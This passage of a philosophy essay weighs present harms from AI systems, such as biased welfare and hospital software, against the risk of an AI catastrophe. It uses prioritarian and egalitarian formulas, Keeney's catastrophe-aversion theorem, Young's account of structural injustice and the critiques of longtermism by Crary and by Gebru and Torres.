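Philosophers who defend longtermism have answered this objection as it applies to future generations. An early version of their best-known paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), sets out the objection as follows. Living conditions have improved over time, so people in the future will probably be better off than people today. If the worse off are given enough extra weight, the best thing anyone can do is help people in extreme poverty now.

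The paper gives two answers. First, future people may be even worse off than today's poorest, because of climate change, misaligned AI or a repressive global regime, and much longtermist work aims to prevent those outcomes. Second, longtermist work raises total well-being so much more that only "quite an extreme priority weighting" would reverse the ranking.

In the later version of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the bolder claim that risk aversion strengthens the case for reducing catastrophic risks, since doing so removes the worst outcomes. They add that similar remarks apply to ex post prioritarianism "with only minor modifications", but they do not work through those modifications.

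The illustration supports a weaker version of that claim. Ex post priority leaves the case for preventing catastrophe roughly intact when the victims of AI harms are no worse off than half of humanity. It strengthens the case only when the weights are very steep or the catastrophe leaves some people with very little. Greaves and MacAskill also specify the ex post formula, and the ex ante one favours present harms more. Their second answer requires a very large gap in unweighted well-being between the two causes, and most of that gap comes from the number of people who may live in the future. The gap is smaller if only the living count, so less extreme weights could close it.

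The answer also depends on the kind of catastrophe. If AI leaves a large population in misery, a prioritarian will give that misery extra weight. If everyone dies and nobody is born afterwards, much of the loss consists of good lives that never happen. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that prioritarians give a bad life more weight than a life that is good to the same degree. They should therefore see less value in securing humanity's future than utilitarians who simply add up well-being.

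Economists have found a similar effect in climate models that include future generations. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) found that low aversion to inequality usually favours the most ambitious climate policy. Higher aversion reduces the welfare lost when the current generation consumes less, but it also shrinks the benefit of making extinction less likely. In some cases the effect went the other way. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) concluded that people with very low and very high aversion to inequality should both support immediate action. Greater priority for the worse off can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for preventing catastrophe, depending on who would bear the costs of prevention and who would be badly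 off if it failed.

### When the victims are far below everyone else

The objection is much stronger if the people harmed start at a far lower level. Suppose the 100 million people whom AI harms start at 4 instead of 25 and still lose one point each, and nothing else in the example changes.

| Formula | Break-even, victims at 25 | Break-even, victims at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.056% | 0.057% |
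| Ex post, √*u* | 0.066% | 0.18% |
| Ex post, −1/*u* | 0.075% | 3.4% |
| Ex ante, √*u* | 0.078% | 0.21% |
| Ex ante, −1/*u* | 0.15% | about 7% |

With −1/*u*, a fall from 4 to 3 counts 50 times as much as a fall from 25 to 24. The weighted harm of the catastrophe hardly changes, because the 100 million are a small part of humanity. In the ex post case, ending the AI harms would now do as much good as lowering the chance of catastrophe by 3.4 percentage points. Few people who work on AI safety would expect any one project to achieve that much, so here a prioritarian could reasonably put the present harms first.

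This result depends heavily on *g*. With the square root, a small gain for someone at 4 counts four times as much as for someone at 64, while with −1/*u* it counts 256 times as much. A prioritarian who thinks 256 times is too much can't rely on the 3.4%. The function −1/*u* also has a fault. Its weight grows without limit as well-being approaches zero, so a tiny benefit to one person just above zero could outweigh large benefits to millions. Adler and colleagues exclude it from the ex post formula when death leaves a person at exactly zero, because the formula is then undefined.

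A one-point loss is 4% of lifetime well-being for a person at 25, but 25% for a person at 4. If AI harms instead reduced the well-being of people at 4 by 4%, the ex post break-even reduction would be 0.027% with the square root and 0.43% with −1/*u*. The objection therefore works only if the victims are very badly off and also lose a large share of their well-being.

### How badly off are the victims of AI harms?

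A lifetime score of 4 is less than a sixth of what the poorer half of humanity has in the example. It would fit a child who dies young, or an adult who has lived in extreme deprivation from birth. Hardly any documented victims of AI harms probably started that low.

The Dutch parents were often poor by Dutch standards, but they lived in one of the world's richest countries and most had decades of life before and after the scandal. The Americans whom the hospital software ranked too low were ill and got less care than they needed, but they were already patients of a large hospital. The data labellers in Kenya earned close to ordinary local wages. They were poor compared with OpenAI's staff but probably not compared with the poorest Kenyans, many of whom have no wage.

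Adler's measure, lifetime well-being, can also give too little weight to a disaster. A parent who loses a home, a marriage and custody of a child may still have a high lifetime average if life was good until then. Someone who thinks that people have a special claim on help while they are in desperate trouble will find this measure too coarse. Adler considers ranking outcomes by how people fare at each moment or stage of life instead, but rejects this, partly because there is no clear way to divide a life into stages. His measure may therefore give no extra priority to victims of a false accusation who are among the worst off this year but not over their whole lives.

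The objection could also rely on AI harms severe enough to leave people among the worst off. If a false accusation took someone from 25 to 4, a prioritarian would count it as heavily as 30 one-point losses with the square root and 126 with −1/*u*. A few ruined lives could then outweigh many missed interviews. But known cases this severe are few compared with the number of people a global catastrophe would harm. Even if the Dutch scandal had pushed all 42,000 parents who came forward from 25 to 4, which is an extreme assumption, preventing it would have been worth a 0.004% cut in the chance of the catastrophe, or about one in 25,000, with −1/*u* and the ex post formula.

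That figure covers one scandal in one country, and nobody knows how many others remain hidden. Still, the 100 million victims in the example is probably an overestimate. Losing one point out of 25 is comparable to losing three years of a 75-year life, and researchers have not shown that AI has harmed anything like 100 million people that badly. The break-even reduction is proportional to the number of victims, so for 10 million it would be a tenth as large.

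### The people the weights favour most

Prioritarian weights give some people a very strong claim, but most of those people are not victims of AI. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria, as their standard for the best near-term spending, and estimate the cost at about $4,000 per life saved. Suppose that a child would die of malaria at 4 without a net and would reach 25 with one. For a utilitarian, saving that child is worth as much as preventing 21 one-point AI harms. The number rises to 30 for an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root, and to 126 for one who uses −1/*u*.

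At the bednet price, an audit would have to prevent each one-point harm for about $190 or less under the utilitarian weighting, $135 under the square root and $32 under −1/*u*. Some repairs to AI systems may be that cheap, because a change like the one to the hospital software can reach millions of patients at once. The standard would be much harder to meet with a slow investigation of one town's fraud software. In either case, giving more weight to the worst off makes it harder for the audit to compete with bednets.

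The bednets can also beat research on catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted work would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such figures. Their estimate assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they call highly conservative, and that the money would prevent one in every hundred such catastrophes. If the price stayed the same at that scale, $1 billion of bednets would save 250,000 lives.

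In the illustration, where only people now alive count, the bednets do about three times as much good as the research for a utilitarian, five times as much for an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root, and 24 times as much for one who uses −1/*u*. This ranking depends on the probability of catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill say that experts tend to put it between 1% and 10%, and at 1% the research would do ten times as much good as in the illustration. It would then do more good than the bednets for the utilitarian and for the prioritarian who uses the square root. With −1/*u*, the bednets would still do more than twice as much good as the research. A regulator who gives the worst off that much weight, and who may spend the money on anything, should therefore buy bednets before funding the research or any audit that costs more than $32 for each harm it prevents.

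## Why equality and avoiding catastrophe can pull apart

The prioritarian formulas are applied to each person separately, so if each person's own prospects stay the same, the score is the same whether people die separately or all together. Many people think this leaves something out. Egalitarians object when some people die and others live, or when some face far more danger than others. Other people hold a view called *catastrophe aversion*, which is the preference that, for the same expected number of deaths, the deaths not come all at once. They consider a thousand deaths in one disaster worse than a thousand scattered deaths. Both concerns seem humane, but they conflict in simple cases.

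### Two village doctors

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney gave the standard definition of a "more catastrophic" risk in 1980. As Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* states it, when two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that would kill more people if it happened is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death.

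Stefánsson imagines Ann and Bob, the only doctors in a remote village that would have trouble replacing them. He describes two choices in which every option has one expected death.

| Option | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Choice 1:* a coin decides which doctor dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| *Choice 1:* a coin decides whether both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| *Choice 2:* Ann is certain to die | 0% | 100% | 0% |
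| *Choice 2:* each has an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Choice 1 is about equality of outcomes. An egalitarian has reason to want Ann and Bob to have the same outcome, but then the village has a 50% chance of losing both doctors. Choice 2 is about equality of chances. It seems unfair to put all the danger on Ann, but splitting it between her and Bob creates a 25% chance that both die.

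The example is persuasive partly because the villagers would suffer too. Losing the second doctor hurts them more than losing the first, because it leaves them with none. A utilitarian who counted the villagers' well-being would want to avoid that without any special dislike of simultaneous deaths. The economist Marc Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe aversion in general rests on knock-on harms like these. His *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) argues that such aversion seems attractive only when people worry that a disaster now will endanger later generations, and that an evaluator should count those generations directly.

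### Keeney's theorem

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney proved that the conflict in the second choice holds generally. When people's risks are independent, sharing them more equally makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

A short proof shows that making two people's risks of dying more equal, without changing the total, raises the chance that both die. Suppose Ann's risk is *p* and Bob's is a smaller number *q*. A policy moves an amount *δ* of risk from Ann to Bob, without making Bob's risk larger than Ann's. The chance that both die goes from *pq* to (*p* − *δ*)(*q* + *δ*), which equals *pq* + *δ*(*p* − *q* − *δ*). The added term is positive because *δ* is at most half the gap between *p* and *q*. If the risks start at 90% and 10%, equalising them at 50% raises the chance that both die from 9% to 25%. The expected number of deaths stays at one, so the chance that nobody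 dies also rises by 16 percentage points.

A "catastrophe" in this sense can be as small as two deaths. If 100 people each face an independent 1% risk of death, the chance that two or more die is 26%. If one person is instead certain to die and the others face no risk, that chance is zero. But the chance that all 100 die from the independent risks is one in 10²⁰⁰. Equal, independent risks do not produce anything like an engineered pandemic, in which many people die together from a shared cause.

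The regulator's research project would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of ten million deaths. If those ten million people instead faced independent risks of 1 in 10,000 each, the expected toll would still be 1,000 deaths, but the actual toll would almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, so equality of chances gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

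### How the formulas rank three risks

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use two people and a coin toss to compare several ways of ranking risks. Being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0. In the *shared fate*, both live on heads and both die on tails. In the *lottery*, exactly one dies, and the coin decides which. In the third case, one person is *doomed* and the other safe, whatever the coin shows. The shared fate is the most catastrophic. The scores below use the square root wherever a formula needs a concave function, and are comparable only within a row.

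| Formula | Shared fate | Lottery | One doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bommier and Zuber, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The utilitarian and the ex post prioritarian are indifferent among all three. The ex ante prioritarian objects to dooming one person, but is indifferent between the shared fate and the lottery because each person has an even chance of dying in both. None of these views gives extra weight to deaths that happen together. Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't either, since it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life.

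Fleurbaey starts from the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. In the lottery, one person always lives and the other dies. The average of the square roots of their well-being levels is 0.5, and squaring it gives the lottery a score of 0.25. The shared fate has an even chance of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. The formula therefore ranks the most catastrophic option highest, because in that option nobody outlives anybody else.

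Fleurbaey has a good reason for building it this way. He argues that if everyone is sure to end up equal, the population is like one person taking a gamble, and an evaluator should approve gambles from which everyone expects to gain. The ordinary ex post formula fails this test because it rejects an even chance of 10 or 42 for people who were at 25. Fleurbaey's formula approves that gamble if everyone gets the same result, since the score is 26, above the original 25. If half the people get 10 and the other half 42, the score falls to 23.2, and the formula rejects the policy.

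The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a formula that can favor avoiding catastrophe over ensuring that people share the same fate. For two people, it values an outcome at [1 − (1 − *εu*₁)(1 − *εu*₂)]/*ε*, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their levels of well-being. Suppose survival counts as 1 and death as 0. With *ε* at 0.5, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth 1.5, so an even chance of two or none scores 0.75, less than one survivor for certain. With *ε* at −0.5, the same gamble scores 1.25, more than one survivor for certain. Since the formula can express either attitude to catastrophe, it is not an argument for either.

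In both formulas, the value of saving someone depends on who else survives. The first survivor adds 0.25 and the second 0.75 in Fleurbaey's formula, compared with 1 and 0.5 in Bommier and Zuber's at *ε* = 0.5. Rheinberger and Treich note that many theorists dislike this feature because the well-being of people a policy doesn't affect can change how the policy is judged. Fleurbaey accepts that under his formula, even how well past generations fared can affect what risks living people should take, but he replies that it is reasonable to worry about descendants ending up worse off than their ancestors.

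### When risks are linked

Keeney's theorem assumes that risks are independent, which they rarely are in a real disaster. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In one of their examples, one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has an independent 1/4 chance, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy then gives each of them a 3/8 chance. If the policy also means that they always die or survive together, the probability that both die triples to 3/8. If it makes their deaths mutually exclusive, that probability falls to zero, and the policy has made the risk both fairer and less catastrophic. For two people, they prove that the conflict remains whenever the correlation between the risks stays the same or rises, so a policy can avoid it only by lowering the correlation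 enough.

New technology can raise the correlation. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which narrows the differences between good and bad drivers but might have a bug that crashes every car on the same day. Welfare software could have a similar effect. Officials in different offices make different mistakes and treat claimants inconsistently, while a single program applies the same rules to everyone but can repeat one mistake in every office.

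Often nobody knows how closely the risks are linked. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, consider a planner who can fully protect two of three buildings from an earthquake, or give each building a two-thirds chance of standing. If the planner fully protects two, exactly one collapses. If the planner protects all three equally, the expected number of collapses is still one, but the chance of losing all three could be anything from zero to one third, depending on the ground beneath them. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in Keeney's model more equality always brings more of this uncertainty about the total loss.

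AI is an even harder case because the probability of disaster is unknown. Stefánsson points out that Keeney's definition requires exact probabilities, so it cannot establish whether the danger from AI is catastrophic. He writes that experts will offer a probability of extinction but would readily accept that it is a guess.

### What people say they prefer

Most surveys suggest that catastrophe aversion, which can conflict with equality, is not a widely shared value. American nuclear regulators assumed otherwise in 1975, when they wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of these, 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate ones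 were. Only 23% wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results on risks to life. People accepted the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and were averse to it in three, and the other three were mixed.

Some of these results are better evidence of how people view fairness than of how they view catastrophe. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin told 53 people that there was too little serum to protect 100 islanders fully. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one chose equal doses, and their views on which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. Equal doses are technically more catastrophic because they raise the variance of the death toll, but only from 8.75 to 9, so these people gave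 up almost nothing for equal treatment.

The exceptions are hard to interpret. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton et al., 1982) found that a majority preferred the certain loss of one unidentified life to an independent risk for everyone. In its survey, 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one person in a group of 100. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred to spread the risk. A Japanese study did find aversion to large nuclear accidents, and 22 senior French officials were strongly averse to disasters, perhaps because they were responsible for local safety.

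Answers also shift with the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people a choice between 400 certain deaths out of 600 and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. 78% chose the gamble when the question described deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when it described the same options as lives saved. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and people find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of victims. The surveys are therefore poor evidence about how anyone should weigh billions of deaths.

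### Is extinction equal?

People who want catastrophe to count for more than its expected deaths need a reason other than fairness. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses an experiment for which other physicists had put the risk of destroying the world below about two in 100 million. Across 8 billion people, a risk of two in 100 million comes to 160 expected deaths. The paper argues that rational people are risk averse, as when they buy insurance, so a risk of this size is at least as unacceptable as the certain loss of that many lives. The analogy with insurance is incomplete, because money matters more to someone who has lost most of it, but it is not obvious that the billionth death is worse than the first. A better reason for the extra weight is that a catastrophe can cause further harms, such as the collapse of a society that has lost most of its members.

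Critics who rely on equality of outcomes have a different difficulty. If everyone dies, nobody is better off than anybody else, so someone who cared only about equality would have to be indifferent between extinction and a world in which everyone flourishes equally. Measuring well-being over whole lifetimes reduces this problem slightly, because a child who dies has had much less life than a pensioner who dies the same day. But that inequality hardly explains why extinction is bad.

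Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several. Adler describes telic egalitarianism as the view that inequality is "a bad-making feature" of outcomes, and lists Larry Temkin and Shlomi Segall among its defenders. An outcome without inequality can still be terrible because of everything people lose in it. Fleurbaey's formula has this structure, since it gives certain extinction a score of zero, below any outcome with survivors, and its preference for a shared fate appears only in comparisons that involve risk.

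That preference can still mean accepting many more expected deaths. With the square root, if a share *s* of humanity dies, the score falls from 1 to (1 − *s*)². In a disaster that kills ten million out of 8 billion, each expected death counts only 0.06% less than a scattered death, but in extinction each counts half as much. The formula therefore ranks a chance of extinction of up to 1.99% above the certain death of 1% of humanity, although that nearly doubles the expected deaths among people now alive. An egalitarian who finds this unacceptable can choose a function with a gentler curve, which gives equality less weight against the number of lives lost.

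## Present harms as structural injustice

The formulas for priority, equality and catastrophe aversion rank outcomes and risks regardless of what made people badly off. Many critics of AI think this leaves out the main point. They describe biased scores, surveillance and low-wage data labelling as *structural injustice*, which is disadvantage that ordinary institutions and practices produce together, often without a single wrongdoer.

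### Young's account

The idea comes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, whose book *Responsibility for Justice* appeared in 2011, after her death. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother of two. In the version in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003), a developer has bought Sandy's building to convert it into condominiums. She spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job in a suburban mall, so she looks for a flat near work, but the few she finds are too expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that landlords want a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she faces homelessness.

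Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy. The letting agent goes out of his way to help her, and the deposit is standard. Young distinguishes her situation from individual wrongdoing, such as a landlord turning a tenant away because of race, and from state repression, such as Robert Mugabe's decision to raze shantytowns in Zimbabwe. In those cases, the victims can name who harmed them. Young also distinguishes her situation from bad luck, such as a lightning strike, because anyone could predict that a housing market of this kind would leave some people without a decent home. For Young, the injustice is that anyone has to be in such an insecure position, whatever choices led Sandy into it.

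Courts usually assign responsibility by asking whose act caused a harm. Young calls this the *liability model* and wants to keep it for crimes and discrimination. For structural injustice she adds the *social connection model*, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame. Finding one party guilty doesn't release the others. People must act together to meet this responsibility, but they have wide discretion over how. They bear more of it if they have more power over the process, benefit more from it, have a stronger interest in changing it or can organise more easily. Victims share the responsibility, and Young thinks they should often take the lead because they know best how a reform would affect them.

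### From data to decision

An invented version of the regulator's welfare-fraud algorithm shows how an AI system can produce such a result. A city has two districts, North and South, each with 10,000 claimants and errors in 5% of claims.

1. *Data.* Inspectors have checked 2,000 claims in North, where their office is, and 500 in South. They found 100 errors in North and 25 in South, and recorded them honestly.
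2. *Labelling.* A contractor's staff mark past claims as "error" or "clean" so that the software can learn from them. Their instructions are to mark every claim without a recorded error as clean, including those nobody checked. The error rate now appears to be 1% in North and 0.25% in South.
3. *Model.* Engineers train the software to predict these labels. It does so accurately, and gives claims from North four times the score of claims from South.
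4. *Purchase.* The welfare agency compares bids on price and accuracy, as its rules require. The test data contain the same mistake as the training data, so the software passes.
5. *Official use.* Caseworkers can make 2,500 checks a year and divide them in proportion to the scores. They check 2,000 claims in North and 500 in South, which means investigating 1,900 honest claimants in North and 475 in South.

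The results go into next year's data and appear to confirm the scores. If the caseworkers started with the highest scores instead, they could make all 2,500 checks in North and investigate 2,375 honest people there and none in South, even though nobody involved wanted to treat North worse.

Himmelreich and Lim (2022) describe similar patterns in real systems in *AI and Structural Injustice*. They note that crime data reflect policing practices as well as the amount of crime. They also examine American hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used predicted costs to measure need. Hospitals may have spent less on these patients because of doctors' assumptions, the distance to clinics or patients' distrust of medicine, none of which the software's makers created.

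Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, begin with the choice of which problem to solve. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people. Developers also need large digital datasets, which are more common in rich countries. A team can therefore make reasonable choices at every stage and still build a tool that mainly helps people who already have good care. Lin and Chen conclude that equal error rates are not enough for fairness, and that not using AI may be the just choice in some areas.

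### Is nobody to blame?

Many people in real cases are less innocent than those in the invented city. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority broke the law and misinformed its regulator. In *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou argues that Young pays too little attention to law. Her example is Toni, a British care worker who will lose her benefits unless she applies for the same insecure agency work that kept her poor. The state made these rules and can change them, although they look legitimate and nobody designed them to hurt her.

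In Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the political theorist Maeve McKeown sorts structural injustice by what powerful people and organisations could do about it. It is *pure* if nobody could foresee or remedy it, *avoidable* if the powerful could remedy it but don't, and *deliberate* if they maintain it because they benefit. She doubts that pure cases exist and holds the powerful morally responsible in the other two. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies her categories to the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, and classes the injustices it finds as avoidable. The invented welfare agency's mistake was also avoidable, because a check of a few hundred random claims in each district would have shown similar error rates.

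Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, takes a stricter view. She suggests that structural injustice is by definition untraceable, but that a structural injustice can become fault-based. On this view, the hospital software's bias stopped being purely structural when Obermeyer and colleagues traced it to the use of costs, and anyone who knowingly kept using the biased version would be at fault.

Young's critics also doubt that she needs a second model of responsibility. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review of her book, gives the example of two people who light separate fires that join and burn down a house. Both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. The liability model can therefore cover harms with many contributors. If so, the software company and the welfare agency may both owe something to the people they wrongly investigated. This matters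 for the dispute over priorities because an obligation to particular victims is harder to postpone than a general responsibility to improve society.

### What a tally of harms misses

Regulators often assess AI by listing its harms and benefits. Himmelreich and Lim argue that such a list can miss how the harms relate to one another. A small disadvantage from one algorithm may hardly affect a patient's health, but it adds to the disadvantages the patient already faces.

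Sandy's case shows why treating harms one by one can understate them. Suppose she has $4,000, and the car and the deposit cost $3,000 each. She can afford either but not both. An analyst who studied each cost separately, assuming everything else went well, would conclude that neither causes homelessness. Similarly, someone might get through a month without benefits by borrowing, or manage without credit while their benefits continue. If a fraud score stops the benefits while a credit score blocks the loan, they could lose their home, even though separate audits of the two programs might each report a minor problem.

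Separate studies can also overstate the benefits of reforms. Removing either of Sandy's costs would save her home, so an analyst who evaluated the two reforms separately and added up the benefits would count the same home twice.

Many harms can have a common cause. If unequal medical spending distorts the data behind 100 programs, correcting one program leaves the other 99 uncorrected, and developers will build new ones from the same records. A reform that removed the inequality in spending could prevent 100 times as much harm, so its break-even risk reduction would be 100 times as large. But the reform would probably cost far more than correcting one program and be less likely to succeed.

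*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) examines a remedy that may be easier, changing the consequences of a decision rather than how the algorithm makes it. In the invented city, the agency could keep paying people while it investigates them. The 1,900 honest claimants in North would still lose time and privacy, but they would keep their income even if the software stayed biased.

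These points can make present harms count for more than a simple list suggests. But someone who wants to maximise well-being can accept them and count harms more carefully, so these points don't show that counting is the wrong method.

### Crary's critique of longtermism

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary writes that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery and leaves harmful socioeconomic structures critically unexamined". She also criticizes effective altruism, the movement longtermism grew out of, which tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

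Crary argues that effective altruists and longtermists compare well-being across places and centuries from a detached standpoint. In her view, recognising an injustice such as racism requires understanding its history and how institutions sustain it. The detached standpoint obscures both, so people who adopt it tend to choose remedies that leave the economic system as it is. Rich donors like such remedies, and their money draws effort away from movements for social change. Her main example is climate change, which two leading longtermists, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, rank below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to cause extinction. She objects that climate change is already killing and displacing people, many of them from groups that have long suffered injustice.

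Some effective altruists reply that their approach allows them to evaluate social movements and structural reforms. Crary rejects this, but some of the evidence supports the effective altruists. Obermeyer and colleagues found a structural bias with ordinary statistics. McKeown cites a programme in the South Bronx that gave tenants free legal help between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. A funder could compare its cost per eviction prevented with that of other projects. Crary's argument has more force for a movement that seeks to change the whole economy. There is no similar trial of such a change, so a funder who wants firm estimates may pass the movement over.

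*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to two essays by the philosopher Émile Torres, also bears on Crary's charge of diversion. It points out that longtermists have helped direct millions to climate charities, but concedes that they spend less on climate change than on AI safety or preventing pandemics, partly because climate change already gets more money from others. Longtermists can therefore care about present suffering and still spend less of their money on relieving it than Crary thinks they should.

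The charge that they ignore structures is weaker for AI. Many safety advocates blame the danger on competition between companies, which each fear that a less careful rival will overtake them if they slow down. Suppose ten companies each skip a safety test, and each skipped test adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A company that ran the test alone would reduce the total only from 1% to 0.9%, and might lose its customers. None of the companies wants a catastrophe, but together they make one more likely, much as many ordinary decisions leave Sandy without a home. The March 2023 open letter fits this diagnosis, since it called for all laboratories to pause together. In McKeown's terms the danger is avoidable, because governments could require every company to run the test. Crary could still object that such a rule would leave the companies' ownership and wealth unchanged.

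### The TESCREAL argument

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Torres made a historical argument about the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of several of these movements hope that humans will be enhanced or settle in space, and much of AI safety developed within the last three.

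Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. In their view, the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

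An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias. Likewise, whether an AI system could escape human control depends on how such systems behave and who can stop them. But origins can be a reason to check whether old prejudices affect which dangers people study and whose lives they value. Crary, for instance, cites a 2013 thesis by the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving a life in a rich country may do more for humanity's future because people there are more innovative. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* replies that Beckstead meant this only with all else equal, and that in practice donations go further in poor countries. That answers the charge that longtermism implies funding the rich first, but not Crary's objection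 to making the importance of saving someone depend partly on how productive they are.

The reply also denies that longtermists must be transhumanists or want to settle space. People can fear an AI catastrophe without belonging to any of the seven movements. The claim that companies use talk of safety to avoid accountability concerns what they do now, so evidence about lobbying and liability could support it even if the history were wrong. The proposal to build systems for defined tasks doesn't depend on the history either. Many people who fear loss of control could support it, since engineers can test a system more thoroughly when they know what it is for.

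### How much priority does a structural injustice get?

A structural explanation shows how a disadvantage arises and persists. Himmelreich and Lim say it must be combined with a theory of justice to show that the disadvantage is unjust. Even that doesn't establish how serious the disadvantage is. Lin and Chen count it as a structural harm when a health-tracking app leaves out menstruation, but few people would consider that as serious as losing a home. A catastrophe caused by a race between AI companies would also have structural causes, so showing that present harms are structural doesn't settle whether to tackle them or catastrophe first.

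Young says that people have a greater responsibility to act where an injustice violates basic rights, affects many people and lasts a long time. This supports action on wrongful benefit cuts, but she gives no rule for comparing an injustice that is certain with a far larger one that may never occur. The regulator is closely connected to the fraud software, but the social connection model lets those who share a responsibility judge how to meet it. The claim that the regulator must fund the audits first therefore requires a stricter duty, one that the regulator owes to the families.

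## Duties of justice against duties to do good

A welfare agency that wrongly stops a family's payments owes that family its money. It doesn't seem to owe anyone in particular a grant for research on AI catastrophe, however useful the research may be. Critics who put present harms first can build an argument with four premises on this contrast:

1. Biased or exploitative AI wrongs identifiable people.
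2. Ending a wrong is a duty of justice.
3. Lowering a remote risk is a duty of *beneficence*, the duty to do good for others.
4. Duties of justice come before duties of beneficence.

It follows that the regulator must fund the audits first, even if the research would do more good. The argument doesn't depend on giving extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do, and people who take the danger of catastrophe seriously can still accept it.

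### How the two duties differ

Philosophers usually distinguish duties of justice from duties of beneficence by whether a particular person has a right to their performance. Someone who fails in a duty of justice wrongs the person who holds that right. Duties of beneficence give no one such a right, so someone who gives to one charity does not wrong the people another charity would have helped. Many philosophers add that the state may enforce duties of justice but not duties of beneficence. They also call duties of justice *perfect*, meaning that they bind on every occasion, and duties of beneficence *imperfect*, meaning that people have some choice about when and how to act.

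In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls gave the best-known statement of the priority of justice. In a passage that Barrett (2022) quotes in *Social Beneficence*, Rawls calls justice "the first virtue of social institutions" and says that people may tolerate an injustice only to avoid a greater one. He then admits that he has probably put this too strongly.

The philosopher John Broome drew a similar line in *Climate Matters* (2012), between duties of justice, which people owe to particular others, and duties of goodness, which are duties to improve the world. He holds that duties of justice usually, but not always, take priority. Bou-Habib, in *Climate Matters for Future People*, recounts two of Broome's examples. A doctor may not kill a hospital visitor and use his organs to save five patients, but a government should build a motorway through someone's farm if enough people would benefit,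 provided that it compensates the farmer.

Broome treats most government climate policy as a matter of goodness rather than justice. Large policies affect when people conceive and therefore which children are born, so he thinks those children cannot complain that another policy would have served them better. He still holds that governments must cut emissions because doing so would achieve so much good, so his distinction doesn't make preventing a catastrophe optional. His argument about which children are born also fits an AI disaster poorly if the disaster might come within a decade, since most of its victims are already alive.

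### Who owes justice to the victims?

The premise that AI wrongs identifiable people is well supported for the Dutch parents, whose names were in the tax authority's files. For the data labellers, their preventable psychological injuries support it better than their low pay does.

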